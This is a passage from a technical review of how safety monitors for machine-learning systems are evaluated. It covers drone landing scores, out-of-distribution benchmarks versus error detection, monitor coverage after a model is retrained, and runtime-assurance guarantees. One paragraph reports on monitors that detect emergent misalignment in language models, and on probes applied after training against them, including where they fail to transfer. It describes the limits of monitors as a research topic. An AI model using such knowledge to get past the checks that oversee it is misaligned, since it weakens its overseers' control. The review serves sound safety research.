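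| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Gain in landing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 81% | 21% | 0.106 |
| With ambiguity rule | 88% | 30% | 0.084 |
| With repeated runs | 81% | 22% | 0.105 |
| With both | 89% | 32% | 0.077 |

In all six conditions, the monitor with both additions had the highest or joint highest recall but improved the landing less than the full-resolution check alone did. For example, when a simulated camera fault shifted the pixels, its recall was 0.821 and its gain 0.053, while the check alone had a recall of 0.695 and a gain of 0.134. This reversal is stronger evidence than the single pair of scores that the definition matters, because both monitors were tested on the same images and the order stayed the same in every condition. But the conditions share the same 70 scenes, so they are not six independent trials.

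The share of safe zones rejected rises along with recall, so an evaluator could have suspected a problem without the landing score. With motion blur, the full-resolution check rejected 94% of the unsafe zones but also half of the safe ones, and its gain was only 0.026. Candidate scoring is therefore too optimistic partly because it leaves out false alarms, which an evaluator could count even when scoring a monitor in isolation.

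But counting false alarms doesn't show how many of them are worth accepting for one extra catch. On images with altered brightness, the ambiguity rule raised the share of safe zones rejected from 17% to 25%, and the gain still rose from 0.144 to 0.164. To see that this trade was worthwhile, the evaluator has to know which zones the drone would have used instead.

Scoring landing zones depends on its own set of judgements. In the drone study, a zone with even one pixel of road, vehicle or building gets the worst possible score, so a zone that clips the edge of a road scores the same as one in the middle of it. Acceptable ground scores between 0.5 and 1. With the study's weights, a zone full of low vegetation scores 1, one full of people 0.83 and one full of trees 0.5. People score better than trees because the drone comes down by parachute and because nobody can see from above what is under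 a tree. Guerin and colleagues say these weights reflect their own understanding of the problem and other settings might need different ones.

The score for the parachute is partly a guess, because the camera looks forward at an angle and doesn't show the ground directly below the drone. The study uses the bottom centre of the picture as a stand-in. If the real landing spot is more dangerous than that area, rejecting every zone is a worse mistake than the score suggests. The landing score also leaves out how long a monitor takes. The monitors with repeated runs took between 24 and 47 seconds per image, while the full-resolution check alone took less than three. According to the study, a long delay can raise the risk of a collision or a power failure.

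### Does the system-level definition give the right answer?

The experiments show that a monitor can look good under one reasonable definition of return and poor under another. For the drone, even which monitor scores best depends on the definition. Guerin and colleagues go a little further when discussing the car, saying that accident scoring considers "the true temporal behavior of the system". That is true of the simulated car, which stops instantly and has no traffic behind it. None of the experiments compares either definition with what happens to real cars or drones, so they can't establish that the system-level figures are correct.

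Only the application can justify the system-level definitions. A braking system exists to prevent collisions, so a detector error that never affects the car's movement does no harm. That is a good reason in principle to score accidents rather than frames, but it doesn't justify the Availability Cost of 0.800. Another team could let the car resume driving, still score accidents and journey time, and get a much lower Availability Cost for the same monitor.

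Error-based scoring overstated the benefit of monitoring for the car and the drone, but it doesn't always do so. The auto-encoder monitor removed 57% of the hazard under error scoring and, if half of the images were altered, 69% under brightness scoring. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to error-based results, such as those that Dario and colleagues later obtained for runway detection by counting detector errors image by image. The size and even the direction of the correction depend on the system and on what it does after an alert.

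## Do out-of-distribution benchmarks show whether a monitor catches errors?

The brightness scoring in the image-classifier experiment was in effect a small out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark. The monitor that scored best on it was only slightly better than chance at finding wrong answers. Larger studies have used many datasets and some of the best-known monitors to test whether this mismatch is common.

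### How researchers build a benchmark

The usual recipe starts from a standard collection of labelled images. Researchers train a classifier on the training part and fit the monitor to the same images. They treat the test part as familiar, or *in-distribution*, and add a second set of images that counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues, who named the rival out-of-model-scope (OMS) setting, list three sources of unfamiliar images:

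- *Novel classes.* The correct label is not one the classifier can give, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a frog. Researchers take such images from another collection, or hold some classes back during training.
- *Shifted conditions*, also called covariate shift. The classes stay the same but the images look different, because of rain, blur or a faulty sensor, for example.
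- *Adversarial inputs.* Someone has altered the image, usually too subtly for people to notice, to make the network fail with high confidence.

A recent example is the test set in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The familiar images come from ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Eight other collections supply novel classes, including textures and handwritten digits, and three variants of ImageNet supply shifted conditions. The main score is AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor scores 100 and random guessing scores 50.

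What counts as familiar is partly a matter of convention. Some benchmarks, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls "full-spectrum", count shifted images of known classes as familiar. On these benchmarks, a monitor should accept a foggy photograph of a dog that it should reject on others. This choice can determine whether a detector appears to work. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test in which all the images of known classes are shifted and the images of new classes are not. The existing detectors in that comparison scored between 49.8 and 69.0.

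### Where familiar and correct come apart

OOD benchmarks are relevant to safety only if a model is right on familiar data and wrong elsewhere. Guérin and colleagues make this assumption explicit with two definitions. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope, D_f, is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = all x for which f(x) = Ω(x)

A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, while a perfect OOD monitor does the same for D_ID, the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

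The two perfect monitors disagree in two regions:

- *Correct outputs on unfamiliar data* (inside D_f, outside D_ID). The OOD monitor rejects good outputs, which reduces availability.
- *Errors on familiar data* (inside D_ID, outside D_f). The OOD monitor accepts wrong outputs, which reduces safety.

The size of these regions can be estimated from the accuracy figures Guérin and colleagues give for the network ResNet-34. It classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its accuracy fell as the team brightened the images. Suppose a test set contains each original image and one brightened copy, and a perfect OOD monitor rejects every brightened copy and no originals.

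| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At factor 2, four out of five alarms reject a correct answer, and about a quarter of the errors go undetected because they occur on ordinary images. It is also unclear whether images at factor 2 should count as unfamiliar, since the network answers correctly on most of them.

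Rejecting an image from a novel class is never a false alarm, because the classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for. The classifier can still make errors on familiar images, and a perfect OOD monitor misses all of them because it accepts every familiar image.

### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues measured both effects on three standard image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with three sets of novel classes, three kinds of shifted images and three adversarial attacks, which gave 27 OOD datasets. Using two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, brought the total to 54 scenarios.

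One study used labels marking which images were unfamiliar to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then checked how well its decisions matched the classifier's errors. In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower for shifted and adversarial images. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was always 1 for novel classes but considerably lower for the other two kinds.

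The recall figure depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Given 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images of novel classes, the classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 63 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a novel class, 10,000 images produce about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on novel ones, and the same detector catches only 14% of the errors. For a system that rarely encounters novel classes, the published recall is likely to be far too high.

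The team also compared six real monitors. Four calculate a score from the classifier's outputs, and two use features from inside the network. One of these two measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The other, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. The researchers ran a statistical test on every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, first with OOD labels and then with error labels, and the results differed. For example, Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images.

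This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulated detector. It shows which differences between monitors were statistically significant, but not how many more errors would go undetected if an engineer chose the monitor with the best OOD results. Outside-the-Box was also the only monitor without an adjustable threshold. The team set the others to the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, so the high recall of Outside-the-Box may partly reflect those settings. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* examines the separate problem of choosing a threshold without knowing the answers.

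The choice between the two settings also affects how to build a monitor. ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are familiar by definition, so an OOD monitor should learn to accept them, while an OMS monitor should not. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain, and its precision stayed at 0.68.

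### Two benchmarks based on errors

Two other groups published large comparisons in 2022 that scored monitors on how well they caught the classifier's errors. Both included as a baseline a very simple monitor from 2016 that needs no extra training. A classifier normally ends with a softmax step, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The baseline treats the highest probability as the classifier's confidence and rejects the image if that probability is too low.

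Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and microscope images of kidney cells. They tested only for errors on data similar to the training data, because most images in a clinic are of that kind. None of the more advanced methods consistently beat softmax, even though several had earlier done well at OOD detection. The result held for two more network architectures, though the team left out three methods that were computationally demanding to retrain.

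Softmax scores were not good enough to rely on either. They detected errors well above chance, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most datasets they still missed many errors at a 20% false-alarm rate. Some of the differences between methods may also be noise. For example, the breast ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, and the classifier was right on about 74% of the test images, which leaves roughly 40 errors to detect.

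The other comparison, called FD-Shifts, covered a wider range of conditions. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that four research communities claim to detect classifier failures but test their methods separately, with different data and metrics. FD-Shifts applies the same tests to methods from all four. It includes ordinary test images, novel classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new varieties of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data.

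The team's main metric is selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. The table compares softmax with Mahalanobis distance, a well-known OOD method that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. Both monitored a vision transformer, a type of large image network, on tests built around CIFAR-100.

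| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Novel classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Novel classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Lower figures are better. The error rates for novel classes are high because every answer about a novel class is wrong. The team also left out errors on familiar images in these tests, so that the scores would reflect only how well a method handles novelty. Even with this allowance, the distance method performs best on only two of the three tests with novel classes. It never performs best when the correct answer is one of the classifier's own classes.

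Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods have an advantage mainly on novel classes that are very different from the training data. The figures in the table don't fully fit this pattern, since the distance method leads on the related classes of CIFAR-10 and trails on house numbers. But they do fit the broader conclusion that OOD methods do best in a narrow range of conditions.

The study also found that rounding can weaken the baseline, so new methods may have looked better than they were in some earlier comparisons. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, very high softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced the baseline's AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9 to 85.9.

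Jaeger and colleagues wanted a metric that takes the classifier's accuracy into account, because some methods retrain the classifier and so change which errors there are to find. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided such metrics, because a more accurate classifier can improve the score even if the monitor is no better at finding errors. Softmax was hard to beat in both studies, so this result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of metric.

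### Do OOD methods even detect unfamiliar data?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a different criticism, that the usual methods are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar data. Some measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the image came from a different distribution. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

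The team demonstrated this with a network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7, barely above chance. Larger networks had similar problems. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the methods based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

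To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although a real monitor wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tested, this "oracle" had an error (1 − AUROC) of over 5% on a difficult set of novel classes. Calling this error irreducible, as they do, is a little too strong, because their oracle could only draw a straight boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible one might separate them better. The practical problem remains, because existing methods did considerably worse than the oracle.

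One popular remedy is to train the network to assign low confidence to a sample of unfamiliar images. In the team's experiment, this improved the detection of most novel classes but reduced the network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. A developer could therefore raise a car's OOD score while making its classifier less accurate in fog.

This criticism applies less to error detection. ImageNet contains many photographs with several objects, and a network is often unsure how to label these. An OOD benchmark counts rejecting such an image as a mistake because the image is familiar, while an error benchmark may count the rejection as correct because the network's single label could well be wrong. This helps explain why softmax can be a poor detector of unfamiliar images but a strong baseline for detecting errors.

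Rankings of OOD detectors are unstable even when the detectors are judged only on OOD detection. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. Mahalanobis distance did well when the familiar classes formed compact clusters, but worse on ImageNet's broad range of classes. *TASTE* (2026) also found large differences between datasets and types of shift, and no method was best in every case.

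Some researchers have already switched to error labels for evaluating monitors. *OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual shift in the field from detecting unseen classes to detecting failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) scores robot monitors on whether they can tell failed attempts from successful ones. Its baselines include several OOD methods, but the labels don't depend on whether the input is familiar.

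### What OOD benchmarks are still useful for

General benchmarks are easy to run and repeat. *Monitizer* (2024), for example, presents a tool that automatically tunes and compares published monitors on a user's own network and dataset, and can choose the best one without expert help. But this convenience is not a strong reason to prefer OOD labels. Guérin and colleagues point out that most OOD datasets can also be used to test error detection, because the correct labels are known and the evaluator only has to run the classifier. They recommend keeping the unfamiliar images but scoring the monitor on whether it detects the classifier's errors. OOD labels are still easier to obtain when nobody has labelled the images, as with a large archive of foggy road footage.

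General benchmarks can also help researchers discard weak methods. Three of the methods in FD-Shifts did not reliably beat simple baselines even on the kind of data they were proposed for, which is a good reason to try other methods. A poor result on one dataset is much weaker evidence, because the rankings often change between datasets. A good result is not conclusive either. Bernhardt and colleagues advise anyone using their benchmark to check its conclusions locally, on data that represent the intended use.

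A stronger argument for OOD detection is that a model can be right by luck. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some shifts remove so much information from an image that a model should not try to handle it, even if it still gives a confident answer. If a camera fault leaves only noise, a classifier guessing among ten equally common classes will be right about one time in ten. An error benchmark counts each rejection of a lucky guess as a false alarm, though most engineers would want the monitor to reject all of these images. For such images, the OOD label is arguably a better guide to what the monitor should do.

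Dario and colleagues give OOD detection a separate task alongside the other kinds of monitoring. Their framework has three types of monitor:

- *ODD monitors* enforce the limits of the operational design domain, such as the permitted approach path.
- *OOD monitors* reject inputs that are within the domain but unlike the training data. They may examine the input and related sensor data, but not the model's internal signals or outputs.
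- *OMS monitors* look for signs of error in the model's internal signals or outputs.

Under this scheme, softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box are all OMS monitors. A true OOD monitor rejects OOD inputs as a precaution, because nobody has evidence that the model works on them. It can also help when a fault disrupts the signals that an OMS monitor depends on. Under the heaviest noise in the runway experiment, the OMS monitor caught only about 6% of the detector's errors, while the monitor based on image statistics rejected every image.

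Dario and colleagues nevertheless scored all three types on the runway detector's errors, so rejecting an image as a precaution counted as a false alarm if the detector handled that image correctly. They consider many such rejections acceptable because heavy corruption is rare in practice. That is a judgement about landing aircraft, and it can't be derived from OOD labels or error labels.

Error labels depend on the model but are still *application-agnostic*. On the retina dataset that Bernhardt and colleagues used, the classifier predicts whether a patient has sight-threatening diabetic eye disease. If it misses the disease, the patient may go blind, and if it reports disease in a healthy eye, the patient may have an unnecessary appointment. The benchmark gives a monitor the same credit for catching either mistake. The monitor's score would also be the same whether a doctor checks every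 image or the classifier works alone.

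## Can a monitor be evaluated separately from the model it watches?

Error labels depend on the model, so the monitor needs a new evaluation each time the model is retrained. This is a heavy burden for makers of self-driving cars, who keep retraining their software on data from their fleets. Road tests can't show directly that each new version is safe enough, because the required accident rates are so low. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a tempting shortcut and explains why it fails.

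The shortcut relies on *monitor coverage*, the probability that a monitor detects and averts a hazardous situation, given that one has arisen. (This is not the "coverage" of selective prediction.) The monitor of the simulated braking car, for example, had a coverage of about 50%. The shortcut works like this:

1. Measure the monitor's coverage once, using many simulated hazards.
2. Measure how often the model creates hazards.
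3. Multiply the hazard rate by (1 − coverage) to get the accident rate.
4. After retraining the model, repeat only steps 2 and 3.

Estimating these two numbers takes much less testing than estimating the accident rate directly. If the monitor is simple and never changes, it seems reasonable to assume its coverage stays constant.

### How retraining changes coverage

Coverage is an average over the hazards that a particular model creates. Suppose a car's controller creates two kinds of hazard. The monitor averts 95% of type A hazards, such as braking too late behind another car, but only 20% of type B hazards, such as turning into the path of a cyclist. The developers then retrain the controller. The table gives figures per million kilometres.

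| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Type A hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Type B hazards | 10 | 30 |
| All hazards | 100 | 40 |
| Accidents from type A | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Accidents from type B | 8 | 24 |
| All accidents | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Monitor coverage | 87.5% | 38.8% |

The new controller creates fewer hazards, but the car has almost twice as many accidents. With the old coverage figure, the shortcut would predict 40 × 0.125 = 5 accidents, about a fifth of the true number.

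Coverage can also fall without any increase in accidents. If type B hazards had stayed at 10, coverage would have dropped to 57.5%, but accidents would have fallen to 8.5. The shortcut would still have predicted too few accidents, at 2.5. As long as the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before, accidents can increase only if some kind of hazard becomes more common.

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) worked out the general result for any program paired with a monitor that checks its output. In their example, the program calculates sines, and one of the monitor's rules rejects any answer above 1, because no sine exceeds 1. Suppose the right answer is 0.84, but a bug makes one version of the program answer 1.3 and a different bug makes another version answer 0.5. The monitor always catches the first error and never catches the second, so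 its coverage is 100% with the first version and zero with the second. Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage is a property of the program and monitor together, and that nobody can define it without assuming a particular program or a population of possible programs.

Measuring coverage separately for different conditions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a car does half its driving by day and half at night. Its model fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions by day and 9 in 1,000 at night, and the monitor's coverage is 90% by day and 50% at night. An evaluator who averages by driving time gets a failure rate of 5 in 1,000 and a coverage of 70%, which gives 1.5 undetected failures per 1,000 occasions. The true figure is 2.3, because most failures happen at night, when the monitor is weakest. Popov and Strigini express the difference as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities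 rise and fall together:

undetected failures = average failure rate × (1 − average coverage) − covariance of failure rate and coverage

Here the covariance is −0.8 per 1,000, and 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Its sign is generally unknown, so an estimate that leaves it out could be too high or too low. Weighting coverage by failures instead of driving time gives the correct coverage, 54%. But that requires knowing how often this model fails by day and at night, and retraining can change both rates.

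According to Popov and Strigini, a new version of the model can't make the system worse if it corrects some of the old version's errors and makes none in cases that the old version got right. Their formula implies that the remaining errors must also not become harder to detect. If a sine program used to answer 1.3 and now answers 0.5 for the same input, it is still wrong, but a monitor that rejects values above 1 no longer catches the error. Developers can check both conditions on test cases, but they can't guarantee that a retrained neural network will meet them on all other inputs.

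A coverage figure can carry over if a change affects how many faults occur but not which kinds. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer exposed to cosmic rays. Engineers can measure its coverage under stronger radiation with the same composition and spatial distribution, because the stronger radiation produces more faults without changing the mix. The argument fails if a second fault strikes before the system has dealt with the first. No such physical law keeps the mix of errors constant when a model is retrained. Benchmarks that rank several products by how well they handle a standard set of inserted software faults have no such law to rely on either. The inserted faults may not resemble a product's real ones, so the best product could be ranked last.

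### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, the driving simulator that Guerin and colleagues had also used. A single neural network, trained by trial and error with rewards, drives the car. They saved it at five stages of training, called C1 to C5. The monitor contains no machine learning and has its own sensor, a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor compares two successive scans to estimate how fast the car is approaching objects ahead, and triggers emergency braking if it calculates that a crash is near.

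Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The team ran each scenario twice:

1. The car drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination.
2. The simulator replayed the run with the monitor switched on but unable to brake.
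3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the team allowed the monitor to brake.
4. If the car avoided the crash, the monitor had succeeded.

Keeping the brakes disabled until the last two seconds ensured that both runs contained the same hazard. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never encountered the hazard.

The clearest results come from comparing C2 with the more thoroughly trained C5. Crash rates are per kilometre.

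| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 was safer than C2 without the monitor but less safe with it. Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 times with C5, an increase of 13%. The shortcut of reusing the coverage measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5, which is 39% too low.

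The evidence for the fall in coverage is stronger than the evidence for the rise in crashes. If all 600 runs at each traffic level ended in a crash, each coverage figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and coverage fell by 14 to 19 points. On the same assumption, the 13% rise in crashes is about two and a half standard errors. That rise also comes from one of ten possible pairs of controllers, and the difference in the lightest traffic could be due to rounding. Training as a whole still made the monitored car safer, since C1 crashed 0.256 times per kilometre with the monitor.

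The car was also far from roadworthy, since C5 on its own crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres even in the lightest traffic. Terrosi and colleagues stopped training early to get plenty of crashes to count, and they present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

False alarms could do no harm in this experiment, because the monitor could brake only immediately before a known crash. The finding that it made every controller safer was therefore built into the design. Depending on the controller and traffic, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, that averages one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds, though they may well have come in clusters. A real car that braked hard at each alarm could easily be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues add that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could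 complete safely but that would make the monitor brake dangerously, which would be another way for a better controller to make the car less safe.

In one study, giving the monitor its own sensor and conventional software did not make its coverage independent of the controller. The study concludes that developers need to test the two together after every change to the controller.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

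Average coverage changes with the mix of hazards, but minimum coverage need not. In the worked example, the monitor averts at least 20% of each kind of hazard. If A and B are the only kinds, 40 hazards cause at most 32 accidents on average, whatever the mix. This limit is too loose to be useful, but it would be very useful if the minimum were close to 100%.

*Runtime assurance* aims for such a minimum. In its best-known form, the *simplex architecture*, a decision component switches from the unverified controller to a backup when it detects a danger. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the backup as highly assured but less capable. The usual safety argument has three steps:

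1. Engineers work out from which states the backup can always keep the system safe.
2. The decision component lets the model act only if the system will still be in one of those states at the next check.
3. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by step 1 the system stays safe.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop if its backup can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the decision component checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks at constant speed. The model may therefore keep control while the obstacle is more than 27 metres away; otherwise the backup brakes.

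The argument makes no assumption about how the model chooses its actions, so it holds for a good model, a bad one or a newly retrained one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses this to retrain the neural controller during operation. The backup takes over when the controller proposes something unsafe, and hands back control later. In tests of a related design, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) found that retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the system was ready to hand back control, less than a tenth of the interval between control decisions. The model still affects how often the backup steps in, so the loss of availability depends on both the model and the monitor, even when the safety guarantee does not depend on the model.

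The guarantee needs other assumptions instead:

- *The physical model is accurate.* If ice reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and taking over at 27 metres is far too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* leaves such differences between the real and modelled system to future work.
- *The safety condition covers the relevant harm.* A proof that the car won't hit the obstacle ahead doesn't cover a collision from behind.
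- *The decision component knows the true state.* The calculation fails if the sensor reports an obstacle at 40 metres when it is really at 25. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), the guarantees published so far assume that errors in the estimated state are either zero or random, so they don't cover an attacker who falsifies the measurements.

The last assumption is particularly hard to satisfy in perception. If the distance to the obstacle comes from the neural network that the monitor is supposed to check, the guarantee depends on that network. A separate sensor can measure distance instead, but Dario and colleagues point out that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For those tasks, the monitor has no independent way to check what is in the image.

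A different argument makes the shortcut's multiplication valid. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel and a very simple one, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. They replace coverage with the probability that the simple channel has any flaw that could ever make it fail. Their work grew out of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup.

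Suppose the complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the system must act, and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is flawed. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a flawed simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is flawed is fixed by its design and doesn't depend on the situation, so the probability that the system fails is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. They suggest adding another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement.

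If a retrained model replaces the complex channel, only the new model's failure rate has to be measured again. However, the argument is useful only for monitors that could plausibly be perfect, and a single failure in testing rules that out. The LiDAR monitor missed at least 24% of crashes with every controller, so the probability that it is flawed is 1. We can then conclude from the formula only that the monitored car crashes no more often than it would without the monitor.

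Even with a simple monitor, an assessor may not be able to judge the two probabilities separately. If the model fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and therefore trust the monitor less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues kept the multiplication rule in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but returned to this problem of linked beliefs.

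Rules that enforce the operational design domain (ODD), such as the 70 km/h limit of the SMIRK braking system, are simpler still. The speed limit works with any detector, as long as the speedometer is accurate and the rule is written correctly. But the evidence that the braking system works below 70 km/h comes from tests with one detector. If a retrained detector starts to miss pedestrians at 60 km/h, the car will be less safe even though the rule works as well as before.

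Many of the conditions that matter to a vision model are also hard to write down. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the task. Limits on position or weather may not separate the images a model handles well from those it handles badly. After retraining, developers can keep an ODD monitor, but they still have to check that its limits suit the new model.

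### Monitors that use the model's internal signals

Some monitors stop working properly when the model changes because they depend on signals from inside it. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores which neurons become active when a trained network processes its training data. In operation, the monitor raises an alert if the current pattern isn't close to any stored one. Retraining can change what each neuron responds to, so the stored patterns may no longer be valid. Even a monitor that doesn't read these signals may need a new design. Guérin and colleagues point out that changing a network's architecture or weights will probably change which inputs it gets wrong, and therefore which monitor is ideal.

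Recent experiments with language models show that such monitors sometimes work on models they weren't calibrated on, but not reliably. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor that watches for signs that additional training is making a model broadly harmful. The monitor was calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then applied to other models without recalibration. It transferred well to Phi-4 but much less reliably to Qwen 14B, where the miss rate was 34.5% with a simple linear method for turning the signals into a risk score, and 94.5% and 100% with two more flexible methods. The paper recommends recalibrating the monitor if the model's initial alignment changes.

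After a model is trained further, a rebuilt monitor can work well even if the old one does not. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. Probes newly fitted after further training could distinguish harmful from harmless material almost as well as probes could in the original model. The information was therefore still present, but this result does not show that a probe fitted before the training would have found it.

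*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) proposes defining a model's scope by its internal features. The usual out-of-model-scope (OMS) definition counts an input as in scope if the model's prediction is correct. The paper instead counts it as in scope if the model has found the features it needs to make its prediction. If those features are missing, the monitor rejects the output.

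Their model locates the four corners of a runway in an image from a landing aircraft. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each as a list of 384 numbers. The team built the monitor in four steps:

1. An algorithm learned 512 basic patterns, called atoms, and described each patch as a combination of at most eight of them.
2. The team compared how often each atom appeared in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They called the half with the steadiest rates "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". Contentful atoms should respond to things like runway edges and markings, and stylistic ones to the look of a particular source.
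3. They estimated how much the model relied on each atom, and found that about 82% of the total reliance was on contentful atoms.
4. They trained a simple classifier to decide from the active atoms whether an image was in scope. It rejects an image by default, and each atom it uses can only make acceptance more likely.

One version of the classifier needed only 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were contentful. Its AUROC for separating images with a runway from images without one was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The images without a runway were crops from the same photographs, chosen so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame.

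Passing this test is much easier than detecting the model's errors. An image can contain a clear runway and activate all the right atoms while the model still places a corner too far to one side. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The AUROC measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway, not how many such errors it would catch. The result may also be slightly inflated, because the team learned the atoms from the same set of runway images they later used to test the classifier.

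The definition can apply to any model with suitable internal signals, but the list of required atoms is specific to one trained network. Five repetitions with different random starting points gave similar overall results, though the number of selected atoms varied by about six. It is not yet known whether the atoms keep the same meaning after retraining, which Valentin and colleagues list as future work. Heavy reliance on contentful atoms also does not show that a new version is accurate. A model trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the version that started from a pretrained network, yet its reliance on contentful atoms was almost the same, at 80%.

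## Do component scores predict the safety of the whole system?

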